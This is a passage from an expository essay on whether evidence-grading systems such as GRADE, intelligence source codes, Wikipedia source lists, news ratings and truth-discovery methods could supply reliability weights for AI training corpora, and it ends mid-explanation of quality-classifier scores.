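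*High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low-quality evidence* (Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) compared grades in 207 pairs of original and updated Cochrane reviews. The odds that a low or very low grade would rise to moderate or high were 2.1 times the odds that a moderate or high grade would fall to low or very low (interval 1.19 to 4.12). Of 39 very low grades, nine rose to moderate or high, and no high or moderate grade fell to very low. GRADE's users would expect this, but the result concerns changes in grades, not in effects. New trials usually narrow the confidence interval, which tends to raise a grade, so low grades could change more often even if grades were unrelated to accuracy.

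Djulbegovic and colleagues also compared effect estimates in 192 pairs of reviews. They divided the odds ratio in one version of a review by the odds ratio in the other, so a result of 1 means the estimate did not change. If weak evidence tends to exaggerate benefits, estimates should shift in a consistent direction when the grade changes. The average ratio was 1.02 both when the grade rose from low or very low to moderate or high and when it fell. But the intervals were wide because few reviews changed grade: 0.74 to 1.39 for the 33 that moved up, and 0.44 to 2.37 for the 16 that moved down. The average can also be close to 1 when large errors in opposite directions cancel out.

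This finding is puzzling because earlier research found that particular flaws do inflate results. Djulbegovic and colleagues cite estimates of 11% for inadequate or unclear random assignment, 7% for failure to conceal the assignment and 13% for lack of blinding. They suggest that GRADE loses this information by adding different problems together. A bias usually pushes results in one direction, while imprecision can push them in either, yet GRADE can lower a rating by one level for either problem. Two bodies of evidence with the same grade may therefore have different kinds of error.

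*High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy*, another study by Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues, gives more support to the top grade. It covers 150 Cochrane reviews of randomised trials that later gained new data, and counts how often the effect kept its direction and statistical significance.

| Grade in the original review | Reviews | Same direction and significance after the update |
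|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 93% |
| Moderate | 45 | 76% |
| Low | 48 | 65% |
| Very low | 28 | 75% |

Reviews graded high were stable more often than the rest, but the three lower grades are difficult to tell apart, and reviews graded very low were stable about as often as those graded moderate. The percentages imply 113 stable reviews and 37 unstable ones, which form 4,181 stable-unstable pairs. The stable review has the higher grade in 1,978 pairs and the same grade in 1,102, so the C index is about 0.60. Merging the three lower grades into one only lowers it to 0.59, so nearly all the predictive information in these grades is in the difference between high and the rest.

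The share of reviews whose results stayed stable fell more steadily with the number of limitations the original reviewers recorded, from 93% with none to 75% with one, 68% with two and 62% with three. This suggests that reviewers lose some information when they convert their separate judgments into a grade.

The two studies differ on how often estimates graded high held up, with one finding 71% to 76% and the other 93%. Their definitions differ, because Gartlehner and colleagues also required the size of the effect to stay similar. Chance may also explain some of the gap, since the studies had only 17 and 29 cases. In both studies, grades below high were of little use for predicting which estimates would change.

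### Randomised and observational results compared

These tests hardly cover the largest step in most evidence pyramids, the one between randomised trials and observational studies, because Cochrane reviews rely mainly on trials. Djulbegovic and colleagues acknowledge that GRADE might be better at separating trials from other designs than at separating good trials from bad ones. Researchers test the step between designs by comparing the results of trials and observational studies on the same question.

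Some famous cases support ranking randomised trials above observational studies. Observational studies suggested that hormone replacement therapy cut the risk of heart attack by 40% to 50%, and doctors advised millions of women to take it for that reason. A large randomised trial then found that it increased the risk. But a few such reversals do not show how often the two designs disagree.

The newest Cochrane comparison, *How similar are estimates of treatment effectiveness derived from randomised controlled trials* (2024), drew on 34 earlier reviews for its main analysis. The ratio between randomised and observational results averaged 1.08 (interval 1.01 to 1.15), where 1 means no difference. In 23 of the 34 reviews, the two designs agreed on average. The researchers gave this finding a GRADE rating of low certainty, partly because many of the earlier reviews had weak methods.

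*Treatment Effects in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies of Pharmacological Interventions* (Salcher-Konrad, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) compared randomised trials with non-randomised studies on 346 questions about drugs for which a meta-analysis had pooled both. The average ratio between their results was 0.95 (interval 0.89 to 1.02), so non-randomised studies did not clearly make drugs look better or worse than trials did. But on 35% of the questions, one design gave a result at least twice as favourable as the other. These differences largely cancelled out in the average because non-randomised studies gave the more favourable result in 65 of these cases and trials did in 56.

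Randomised trials and non-randomised studies led to different statistical conclusions on 37.6% of the questions. Usually one design showed a clear effect and the other was inconclusive, but on four questions their results contradicted each other. Much of the disagreement is probably due to small numbers, since the typical question had only three trials and two non-randomised studies. The difference between the designs was statistically significant on 15.6% of the questions, about three times the 5% expected if both always had the same true result. The real rate may be higher, because Salcher-Konrad and colleagues could include only questions where reviewers had thought the two designs similar enough to pool.

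Their results also cast doubt on the order within the pyramid. Non-randomised experiments, in which the investigator controls the treatment but does not assign it by chance, made drugs look 19% better than randomised trials did. Observational studies differed from randomised trials by only about 2%, even though their design is less similar to that of a randomised trial.

In nutrition research, too, trials and cohort studies agree on average but can disagree in individual cases. *Evaluating agreement between individual nutrition randomised controlled trials and cohort studies* (2025) matched 54 trials with cohort studies on similar questions. The average ratio between their estimates was 1.00, but the ratio for a new pair would probably fall anywhere from 0.64 to 1.56. In nine pairs (17%), the estimates differed by more than chance would explain.

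To set a reliability prior for a study design, we need to know how far its results typically are from the truth. Comparing trials with cohort studies cannot establish this, because a disagreement between them does not show which is wrong. If both studies are well run and address the same question, randomisation is a good reason to trust the trial. But the studies often also differ in their patients, doses and outcomes, and then both results may be correct.

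### Objections to ranking evidence by type

In *Down with the Hierarchies* (2013), the philosopher Jacob Stegenga argues that medicine should stop using evidence hierarchies, even the most sophisticated ones. Some of his objections concern how to weight a study's different strengths. In a paper on quality assessment tools, which are checklists that reviewers use to score single studies, he notes that dozens of these tools exist and that they often give the same study different scores. He argues that no fact about the study settles which score is right, because equally reasonable people can weight its features differently.

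Two checklists can rank the same studies in opposite orders. Suppose a randomised trial lost track of a third of its patients, while a cohort study followed everyone. A checklist that gives three points for random assignment and one for complete follow-up scores the trial higher, by 3 to 1, and swapping those points puts the cohort study ahead by the same margin. Training can get raters to apply either checklist in the same way, but it doesn't establish which checklist they should use.

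Pyramids also leave the meaning of "higher" unclear. If it means that every randomised trial is stronger than every cohort study, it is false, because some trials are tiny or badly run. It could mean that an ideal trial is stronger than an ideal cohort study, which is plausible for questions about treatment effects but is little help in judging the flawed studies that researchers actually publish. Or it could mean that a typical trial is stronger than a typical cohort study. A fixed reliability prior depends on this last claim, which can only be checked with data from the field in question. Even where the claim is true, a pyramid ranks study designs without measuring the gap between them, so it gives no reason to weight trials and cohort studies at 0.9 and 0.8 instead of 0.9 and 0.3.

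Evidence pyramids also rank evidence about how a treatment works below statistical evidence. Clarke, Gillies and colleagues (2013) argue in *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy* that it complements statistical evidence and should not rank below it. The covid-19 antibody drugs fit this argument well, because the warning that they might fail against the omicron variant came from laboratory tests, not trials. Anyone who always ranked trials above laboratory work would have kept using the drugs.

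Stegenga's most ambitious argument is a proof. Stegenga (2013), in *An impossibility theorem for amalgamating evidence*, compares combining evidence with holding an election. Each type of evidence acts as a voter and ranks the rival hypotheses by how strongly it supports them. The task is to turn these rankings into one overall ranking. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow had proved that no voting rule can always do this for two or more voters and three or more options while meeting four conditions that look reasonable. Applied to evidence, they are:

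- **Unrestricted domain.** The method must work for every possible combination of rankings.
- **Unanimity.** If every type of evidence supports hypothesis A more strongly than B, the overall ranking must put A above B.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The overall order of A and B must depend only on how each type of evidence orders A and B, whatever it implies about other hypotheses.
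- **Non-dictatorship.** No single type of evidence may fix the overall ranking in every case.

Suppose researchers are considering infection, diet and heredity as causes of a disease. Experiments support infection most, then diet, then heredity. Laboratory work supports diet most, then heredity, then infection. Population studies support heredity most, then infection, then diet. Two of the three types of evidence favor infection over diet, two favor diet over heredity, and two favor heredity over infection, so majority rule produces a cycle and no cause ranks first. A strict pyramid avoids the cycle by always using the ranking from the top type of evidence, but this violates the condition against dictatorship.

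Lehtinen (2013) replies in *On the Impossibility of Amalgamating Evidence* that evidence differs from votes because scientists can often compare how strongly different findings support a hypothesis and how reliable each method is. Arrow worked with rankings alone because economists doubted that anyone could compare how strongly different people feel. Scientists already make some comparisons of evidence when they decide what to include, since leaving a finding out gives it a weight of zero.

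Lehtinen illustrates this with scores that produce the same cycle. Put into the disease example, they are:

| | Experiments | Laboratory work | Population studies | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Diet | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Heredity | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 |

The rankings alone don't determine an answer, but with equal weights diet has the highest total. Suppose researchers learn that the population studies are extremely reliable and the other two types are not, so they give the population studies a weight of 1 and the others 0.1 each. Heredity then has the highest total, at 1.03, against 0.20 for infection and 0.19 for diet. Discarding the scores and weights created the puzzle. The theorem is also harmless unless the rankings form a cycle, and researchers can check for one by going back to the evidence.

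Lehtinen seems right that the theorem poses little problem for ordinary practice. A meta-analysis pools effect sizes on a shared scale and never reduces them to rankings. GRADE rates the certainty of one conclusion at a time, which is a different task from ordering rival hypotheses. But Lehtinen's reply doesn't support using a fixed formula. In the example, the answer depends entirely on the weights, and Lehtinen agrees that no algorithm can set them for different types of evidence. If researchers know nothing about the relative reliability of their sources, Lehtinen advises them to look for that information first and not to combine the sources without it. Even when they know something, they should usually examine the evidence and how it was produced before applying a mechanical rule.

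Another critique accepts that strong evidence can be identified but questions how people use it. In *Two Dogmas of Evidence Hierarchies*, Blunt argues that hierarchies depend on two mistaken assumptions. One is that people can and should appraise a piece of evidence in isolation. The other is that treatment decisions are most likely to be good when based on information supported by strong evidence.

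Blunt's main worry about the second assumption is that trials are best at measuring average effects. Suppose a drug lowers pain by 10 points on average. It might lower everyone's pain by 10 points, or lower half the patients' pain by 20 points and do nothing for the others. Reviewers could have high certainty about the average in both cases, but a patient would want to know which case applies and whether age or some other feature predicts who benefits. The evidence on those questions may be weaker, and a clinician who considered only the strongest evidence would miss it. A search system that ranked documents by grade alone could make the same mistake by placing a document that reports a well-supported average above a less certain study of patients like the one asking.

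### Ratings as structured judgments

GRADE's defenders can answer many of these criticisms by pointing out that a rating is a structured judgment, not a measurement. *GRADE guidelines 1* (2011) recommends that reviewers publish an evidence profile, a table that gives the size of the effect for each important outcome and detailed reasons for the rating. A reader who thinks the reviewers chose the wrong threshold can find it, change it and see whether the grade changes. This makes the source of a disagreement easier to find, though it may not settle the disagreement.

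GRADE requires reviewers to state their reasons, which is a good answer to the complaint that raters disagree. Two doctors who read the same studies without GRADE would disagree too, and more often, if the results of Mustafa and colleagues apply to them. They would also have more trouble finding out why. The requirement is a partial answer to Stegenga as well, because reviewers who state their reasons can at least argue about how much each flaw should count.

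The answer is weaker against the predictive tests, because reviewers' certainty about an effect should help predict what later trials find. High grades appear to do so, at least in the larger set of updated reviews. There is much weaker evidence that moderate, low and very low grades differ in what they predict, so a developer would have little basis for weighting those three grades very differently.

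People can challenge a rating effectively only if they read the reasons for it. A doctor can look at an evidence profile, see that the reviewers lowered the rating because the trials enrolled younger patients, and ignore that reduction when treating a young patient. If a developer converts the rating to a weight of 0.5, the training software applies that weight whatever the reason for the rating. A grade used this way has to work as a measurement, so it can no longer be defended as only a judgment.

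## How the sources in a corpus could be rated

Almost no text in a training corpus has a GRADE rating, so a developer who wanted reliability weights would have to produce the ratings first. The most direct approach is to apply GRADE's criteria to each document. Others who handle large amounts of unverified text, such as intelligence officers, Wikipedia editors and companies that review news sites, mostly rate the source instead.

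### GRADE's five domains and a single web page

A page on a supplement shop's website might claim that turmeric relieves knee pain. GRADE has five reasons for lowering a rating, which reviewers call domains, and each requires different information about that claim.

| Domain | What a rater needs | Can one web page supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | How the author arrived at the claim and who gains from it | Often, at least in part |
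| Indirectness | The question that someone is asking | In retrieval, but not in pretraining |
| Imprecision | An estimate with a margin of error | Rarely |
| Inconsistency | Other findings on the same question | No |
| Publication bias | Signs of findings that never appeared | No |

Risk of bias, a criterion used to grade medical evidence, applies fairly well to sources in a corpus. For example, a rater can tell from a shop's page alone that the shop earns more if readers believe its claims about its products. But medical checklists cover random assignment and blinding, which don't apply to a news report or a forum post, so someone would have to write a new checklist for each kind of text. The rating should also differ between claims from the same source, as GRADE's ratings differ between outcomes, because the same shop is probably accurate about its delivery charges.

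A system can rate indirectness during retrieval but not during pretraining, because only retrieval provides a question to compare with the document. If a user asks about arthritis in people and the page relies on a study of rats, the system can rank the page lower.

Imprecision has no meaning for most text, because a sentence such as "The Danube flows through Budapest" has no sample size or confidence interval. If a developer treated vague wording as imprecision instead, an invented figure with two decimal places would get a better rating than a range that reflects real uncertainty.

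Inconsistency and publication bias are properties of a whole body of evidence. To rate inconsistency, a developer would have to find the other documents about turmeric and knee pain and compare them. Publication bias is harder to rate because it depends on results that were never published. *Nurse-Led and Nurse-Involved Antimicrobial Stewardship in Hospitals and Primary Care*, a plan for a systematic review, proposes to look for it with a funnel plot only where at least ten studies contribute to a result. A funnel plot charts each study's result against its precision, and a gap on one side suggests that some studies are missing. The web probably has the same problem, since people whom turmeric did not help have little reason to write about it, and there is no register that would show which accounts are missing.

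Developers can easily overlook these differences. *Brain AI Scientist* (2026), a system of AI agents for psychiatric brain-imaging research, includes a prompt that asks a language model to rate all five GRADE domains from the text of a single study. The model can answer "unclear" for publication bias, but it has to rate inconsistency as low, moderate or high, even though it has no other studies to compare. The prompt also asks for the strength of a recommendation, which GRADE panels decide only after weighing benefits, harms and costs. The output will look like a GRADE assessment even when the model lacks the information it needs to make one.

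GRADE's domains transfer more naturally to a body of research outside medicine. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of AI systems that decide which model or component should handle each input, adapts the domains to machine learning. It started descriptions of the field at high certainty and claims that one family of methods outperforms another at low certainty, partly because researchers had chosen their own baselines. Its final ratings for the performance claims were all low or very low. These ratings may be fair, but they give a developer little help in weighting one performance claim against another.

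Developers can also copy ratings that reviewers have already made. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) links the medical claims in its marking scheme to records of the documents behind them. Each record has a field for the source's tier. Guidelines and regulators' safety documents are in the top tier, professional consensus statements are in the middle, and textbooks and hospital procedures are at the bottom. The certainty of the evidence, as reported in the source, and the strength of the recommendation have their own fields, so neither is confused with the tier or with the other. However, a record can include a certainty rating only if someone has already graded the evidence.

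### Low certainty and falsehood

Even a correct GRADE rating can mislead a developer who converts it straight into a weight. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, an overview of systematic reviews, gives "very uncertain" as GRADE's standard wording for a treatment's effects at the lowest grade. This wording, like the "may" that marks low certainty, leaves open whether the treatment works. Reviewers with good evidence that it fails would report high certainty of little or no effect.

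For example, suppose the evidence on whether a herb prevents colds is of very low certainty. A corpus has ten documents on the question, each with a weight of 1. Seven claim that the herb works and three claim that it does not. If a developer cuts the weight of all ten to 0.1, the shares remain 70% and 30%, so the best-fitting model still gives a 70% probability to the herb working. If the developer cuts only the seven favourable documents to 0.1, their total weight is 0.7 against 3 for the others, and the model gives an 81% probability to the herb not working, although nobody has established that either.

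The model does not learn in either case that the answer is unknown. It could learn this from the systematic review that produced the rating, which correctly states that the effect is very uncertain. A rule that gave a small weight to any document containing the words "very low certainty" would reduce the influence of some of the most accurate text on the subject.

This mistake would affect a lot of medicine, since about half of the 150 Cochrane reviews that Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues followed were graded low or very low. A weight near zero would also be far too low as an estimate of the chance that a result will hold up, because most of the results graded very low did hold up after an update.

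### The Admiralty code

Intelligence services have long had a separate category for "unknown". The Admiralty code, which dates from British naval intelligence in the Second World War and is now part of NATO doctrine, gives each report a letter and a number. The letter rates the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if nobody can judge its reliability. The number rates the information from 1 (completely credible) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if nobody can judge its credibility.

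Officers are supposed to assign the letter and number independently. If a usually reliable informant reports something that contradicts everything else the service knows, the rating might be B5. If an informant with a record of fabrication passes on something that other sources have confirmed, the rating might be E1. A reliability prior corresponds to the letter alone, so it would give the confirmed report the same low score as the informant's fabrications.

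The code also separates a new website (F) from one with a record of publishing falsehoods (E). A single score between 0 and 1 has no obvious place for F. Very low certainty in GRADE is closer to a 6 than to a 5.

Irwin and Mandel (2019) report that, in practice, officers give most sources a B2, and suggest that the grade is popular because it lets officers mark information as valuable without sounding overconfident. If nearly everything is a B2, the code cannot separate good reports from bad ones. Irwin and Mandel also criticise the code's vague criteria. One officer could take "usually reliable" to mean right 60% of the time, and another 90%.

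The people who read the ratings also have to interpret them. In *The effect of source reliability and information credibility*, Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) showed 74 intelligence analysts and 175 other people information with different combinations of the two ratings. They asked them to judge separately how accurate, informative, trustworthy and useful the information was. The code has no formula for combining a letter and a number into any of these judgments. A retrieval system would need one, because it has to rank a B4 document above or below a D2.

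### Wikipedia's list of perennial sources

Wikipedia's editors keep a public list of "perennial sources", whose reliability they have discussed repeatedly. For *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia*, D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2024) collected the English list on 30 March 2023. Editors considered 184 web domains generally reliable and 178 generally unreliable, and had no consensus on 137. They had deprecated another 125, which means that articles should almost never cite them, and had blacklisted 569.

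Only 15% of these domains were rated generally reliable, but that figure does not describe the web as a whole, because sources get onto the list by causing arguments or spam. Editors also rate sources through discussion rather than by counting errors, so "generally reliable" does not correspond to any particular error rate.

The English list is by far the most extensive, and only 12 other language editions had one. D'Ignazi and colleagues therefore tried to predict a domain's status from how editors treat links to it, which does not require reading the articles. They collected the edit histories of 84,027 English articles on climate change, covid-19, biology, history and the media, along with 335,809 versions in other languages. They computed 52 features for each domain, such as how many articles cited it, how long those links lasted and which kinds of editors added or removed them. They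 then trained a classifier to separate the generally reliable domains from the unreliable, deprecated and blacklisted ones.

For English articles on climate change, the classifier caught 83% of the unreliable domains, and 83% of the domains it flagged were on the unreliable side of the list. Useful clues included how long a link survived and who removed it, with removal by registered editors suggesting that the domain was unreliable. The classifier performed similarly in other languages with many active editors but worse in those with fewer. For climate change, it beat random guessing in only 44% of the languages with the fewest editors. Training on several languages together improved these results.

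Some of the classifier's mistakes show how editors' behaviour can differ from their stated rules. It rated ResearchGate, a site where academics share papers, as reliable. The site is listed as unreliable because it does not check what people upload, but editors often link to it for free copies of peer-reviewed articles. The classifier also gave *Science-Based Medicine*, which is listed as generally reliable, only a 20% probability of being reliable in biology articles.

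The classifier may partly be detecting whether editors follow the list. It performed notably worse on edits from before July 2018, when the list came into use, even with the same amount of data. Editors who follow the list delete the links it warns against, and the classifier learns from those deletions. It will have no such deletions to learn from for a source that editors have never discussed.

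### Scores for news sites

Several organisations rate news sites. NewsGuard, a company that employs trained journalists as raters, scores each site on nine criteria. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), a study of misinformation on social media, uses these scores to measure the credibility of sources, not the accuracy of individual articles. NewsGuard also considers practices such as how a site corrects its errors. A site could correct errors promptly and still make many of them, so the scores are related to reliability but do not measure it directly.

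Lin and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared several sets of ratings and found broad agreement about the sites that the sets had in common. They combined the sets into one score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the ratings that varies most from site to site. If the sets tend to be correlated, this sum mostly reflects what they share, and one rater's peculiarities matter less. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, chose the combined score for their experiments because they considered it more robust than any single set.

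As with GRADE, raters can agree and still be wrong, since they may all reward the same visible features. Some ratings also conflict. D'Ignazi and colleagues found that scores from Media Bias/Fact Check, a popular rating site, matched Wikipedia's list only weakly. That list classes Media Bias/Fact Check itself as generally unreliable, and no method of averaging ratings can settle who should do the rating.

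The larger problem is that many sources have no rating. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) examined notes that language models and human volunteers had written to correct posts on X. The combined score of Lin and colleagues covered 60.2% of the links in the models' notes and 42.0% of those in the volunteers' notes. Coverage of a training corpus is likely to be much lower, because ratings of news sites do not cover the patents that make up much of the Common Pile, or chat logs and most forums. *Friends as Sensors* left posts with unrated links out of its analysis of quality. A developer who did the same would discard most of the corpus, and one who gave unrated sources a low weight would be treating sources whose reliability cannot be judged (F) as if they were known to be unreliable (E).

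### Truth discovery

Truth discovery estimates reliability from the claims themselves, without human raters. A source is accurate if its claims are true, and a claim is probably true if accurate sources make it. The method starts with a guess about each source's accuracy, uses it to judge which claims are true, then re-estimates each source's accuracy from those judgments. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates stabilize.

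Dong and colleagues (2015) applied the idea to the web in *Knowledge-Based Trust*. They used software to extract facts from web pages, so they also had to estimate how often the software misread a page. Otherwise they would have rated sites lower because of the software's errors.

The method judges a claim by combining the accuracies of the sources that assert it. Suppose a yes-or-no claim starts at even odds of being true. A source that is right 90% of the time would assert the claim with a probability of 0.9 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. Its assertion therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, raising them to 9 to 1. A second independent source with the same accuracy multiplies them by 9 again, to 81 to 1, which is a probability of 98.8%. If the second source had copied the first, it would have made the same assertion whether or not the claim was true, so the odds would stay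 at 9 to 1.

A source with accuracy p multiplies the odds of a claim it supports by p/(1 − p). A source that is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds by only 1.5, so five such sources, if independent, multiply them by 7.6. That is less than the factor of 9 from one source that is right 90% of the time. A source that is right half the time has no influence, because it multiplies the odds by 1. If accuracies were used directly as votes, two sources with accuracy 0.6 would wrongly outvote one with accuracy 0.9.

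Agreement between independent sources is stronger evidence when a question has many possible wrong answers, because the sources are less likely to make the same mistake. If a question has ten possible answers, all equally likely at first, and two independent sources are each right 90% of the time, with errors spread evenly over the nine wrong answers, then the odds that an answer they agree on is right are 729 to 1.

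A small example shows how the loop works. Five websites, A to E, answer ten yes-or-no questions. On each of the first nine, four sites agree and one dissents. C, D and E dissent three times each, and A and B never do. On the tenth, A and B answer yes and the other three answer no.

In the first round, all the sites count equally, so the majority answer to the tenth question is no. A and B have agreed with the majority on nine questions out of ten, and C, D and E on seven. In the second round, the method uses these figures as accuracies. The two yes answers multiply the odds of yes by (0.9/0.1)², or 81, while the three no answers multiply the odds of no by (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7. The odds are now about 6 to 1 in favour of yes. C, D and E then fall to six out of ten, which makes yes even more probable in the next round.

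The result changes if D and E copy all their answers from C. These three sites then win every vote, so the first round gives them perfect scores. If A and B are right about everything and C is wrong on four questions, A and B score only 60%, and later rounds reinforce the error. Similarly, Krestnikov's small language models no longer favored correct answers when all the errors followed one rule. Truth discovery methods can try to detect copying, for example by looking for sites that share unusual mistakes, but a common medical myth may spread without such clear evidence.

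An outside check on the answers makes the method rely less on agreement. In *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*, Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025) built a system that raises a source's score when its documents help produce a correct answer and lowers it when the answer is wrong. The score changes more when the documents contributed more to the answer. They tested the system on six collections of Wikipedia documents after replacing correct answers with wrong ones at different rates. It performed 10.7% better than a conventional system using the same unreliable documents.

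These scores are running totals and do not estimate accuracy. If every document contributed equally, a source used in 600 correct answers and 400 wrong ones would score 200, while a source used in ten correct answers and no wrong ones would score 10. Scoring also requires knowing which answers were correct. The researchers had the correct answers in their experiment, but people who ask medical questions usually don't.

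### How well software assigns the grades

Identifying a study's design is the easiest part of grading it. *An AI-Driven Live Systematic Reviews in the Brain-Heart Interconnectome* (2025) reports 95.7% accuracy on this task for 164 references, which would be enough to place most studies in an evidence pyramid.

Asking a language model for one overall verdict works less well. Policy Atlas' *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* describes a research tool for policymakers whose developers first asked a model to give each document up to five stars. The ratings were inconsistent, and users couldn't tell what they were based on. In the current version, a model reads the title and abstract and assigns the document to a category such as systematic review or expert opinion. Fixed rules then set the score, with a deduction for causal studies with small samples.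 The developers chose GPT-5.2 for the categorization after comparing several models on 90 human-labelled examples. The new scores are easier to explain, but like a pyramid, they don't reflect how well researchers ran a study.

Language models' results on detailed checklists vary widely. In *Use of artificial intelligence to support the assessment*, a fine-tuned model answered yes-or-no questions about the methods of systematic reviews with more than 80% accuracy on every item. Forero, Abreu and colleagues (2025) tested four general chatbots on 20 systematic reviews, and the best matched human experts on only 58% of judgments with one checklist and 70% with another. *Using Generative AI to Appraise the Quality of Medical Education Research Studies* compared GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with human raters on 1,423 studies. Agreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect,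 depending on what was being rated. It was generally lowest for sampling, data analysis and the validity of the measurements, which require more judgment than looking up a study's design.

Researchers have also reached very different conclusions about how well language models assess risk of bias. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports agreement of 0.98 with human reviewers on Cochrane's current tool for trials. Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, found that ChatGPT-o3 was harsher than human reviewers and identified only 47% of the trials that the reviewers had rated as low risk. A developer who used its ratings would give many sound trials too little weight.

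In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) checked whether ten models followed the rules behind such ratings. Cochrane's tool has 22 questions about how a trial was run, grouped into five domains. Fixed rules convert the answers into a rating for each domain, and the worst domain generally determines the overall rating. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, correctly recognised which follow-up questions applied 98.88% of the time, but its ratings were consistent from start to finish in only 45.13% of cases.

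Inconsistencies between a model's answers and its ratings compound across domains. Gemini's rating matched its own answers in 95%, 58%, 88%, 97% and 99% of cases in the five domains, and the product of these figures is about 47%. A developer could remove most of this inconsistency by having ordinary software apply the rules to the model's answers, but that would not correct wrong answers. In a separate set of trials, the ten models gave the wrong rating in 19% to 40% of cases even when they had found the right passage.

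A full GRADE rating requires judgments about the whole body of evidence. *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) tested a program on 115 Cochrane reviews. The program's grades matched those of human reviewers in 63.2% of cases. The kappa was 0.44, the same as between the two human reviewers in Hartling and colleagues' bronchiolitis review. The program was 97% accurate for imprecision but only 73% accurate for risk of bias. It judged imprecision from the number of participants, which is much simpler than deciding whether a confidence interval crosses a threshold that matters to patients.

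GRADE's developers plan to keep people in the process. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes GRADErater, an official tool that applies explicit decision rules under human oversight. *GRADE Meets AI* (Guyatt, 2026) lists what reviewers still have to specify when they use AI, including the question, the threshold, the minimal important difference for every outcome and how to treat studies with a high risk of bias. These choices are manageable for a systematic review, but in a corpus someone would have to make them for every question that its documents help to answer.

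Published accuracy figures may also be too high. *Large language models for systematic reviews* examined 229 studies that tested models on this kind of work. Very few explained how the researchers had kept their test data from influencing the model's set-up. Such influence can make a model look more accurate than it is.

Models can rate websites too, but they often rely on limited information. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three models from 2024 the homepage text of 2,302 news sites. The models recognised 85% to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considered unreliable. They were less accurate on reliable sites, and GPT-4o mini marked 33% of them as unreliable. All three made this mistake more often with right-leaning sites than with others.

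A model that wrongly flags 33% of reliable sites would make many mistakes if most sites were reliable. Suppose 900 of 1,000 sites are reliable and the model catches 97% of the other 100. It would flag 97 unreliable sites and 297 reliable ones, so about three quarters of the flagged sites would be reliable.

Ashkinaze and colleagues asked more recent models, including GPT-5, to rate news sources before considering their claims. The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the combined score of Lin and colleagues, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The ratings are probably worst for obscure sites, where developers most need help because human raters have already covered the famous ones. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) gives examples from a Llama model. The model rated one site low because it could find no information about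 the site, and gave another a medium rating after guessing from its name that it was a local newspaper. Media Bias/Fact Check also rated the first site low, so an accuracy test would count the model as correct even though it had only treated a lack of information as a sign of unreliability.

### The cost of rating a corpus

A person takes nearly 20 minutes to assess the risk of bias in one study, according to Huang, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Automated tools for evidence quality assessment*. At that rate, a billion documents would take about 333 million hours, or 167,000 people working full time for a year. Rating that many documents would require automation, but half of the 12 tools in their review still needed human oversight, and researchers had evaluated 58% of the tools only on randomised trials.

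Language models can read a billion documents much more cheaply than people can. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the collection has a trillion. At an assumed price of $0.10 per million tokens, one reading would cost $100,000, and at $2 it would cost $2 million. Asking 22 questions, each with a fresh reading of the document, would raise these figures to $2.2 million and $44 million, not including the cost of generating the answers. The developer would still have to pay people to check a sample, and checking would be slow for claims that require specialist knowledge.

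Rating sources takes less work than rating documents because each rating covers many documents. D'Ignazi and colleagues found links to 376,566 domains in the Wikipedia articles they studied. At an hour per domain, about 190 people working full time could rate them all in a year. Each rating would then apply to every document from its domain, so ResearchGate's rating would cover both the free copies of peer-reviewed papers and everything else that people have uploaded there.

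## What quality filters for training data select

Developers of training datasets already score billions of web pages with quality classifiers and keep the highest-scoring ones. If those pages were also more accurate, the scores could serve as reliability weights with almost no extra work.

### How a classifier learns what to keep

The developer first chooses a reference set, the texts that the classifier will learn to treat as good. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, using Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit as the reference set. Other developers have used collections of instructions with answers, or pages about mathematics. The developer also takes a random sample of ordinary web pages for contrast.

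Software then turns each document into numbers. In the Apple study *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to represent each document as a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding. Documents with similar content and style get similar lists. Simpler filters count words and short phrases instead.

The developer trains the classifier on equal amounts of text from the reference set and the web. A common type of classifier multiplies each number representing a document by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights so that reference documents score close to 1 and web pages close to 0. The developer then scores every page in the web collection and keeps the highest-scoring pages, such as the top 10%.

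Gururangan and colleagues' version of the GPT-3 filter correctly identified the origin of 91.7% of the documents in a test. But the labels used to train such a classifier record only each document's origin, not whether its statements are true.

### What the score measures

If the training data contain equal numbers of documents from both groups, the best possible classifier would give a document x the score

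s(x) = pH(x) / (pH(x) + pL(x))

Here pH(x) is the document's probability under the reference set, and pL(x) is its probability under the web. The score is the probability that x came from the reference set if it was equally likely to be drawn from either group. Dividing the numerator and denominator by pL(x) gives r / (r + 1), which increases with r, where r = pH(x) / pL(x). The ranking therefore depends only on how much more common a document is in the reference set than on the web.

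As a result, a document that is less typical of the reference set can get a higher score. Here are two invented examples:

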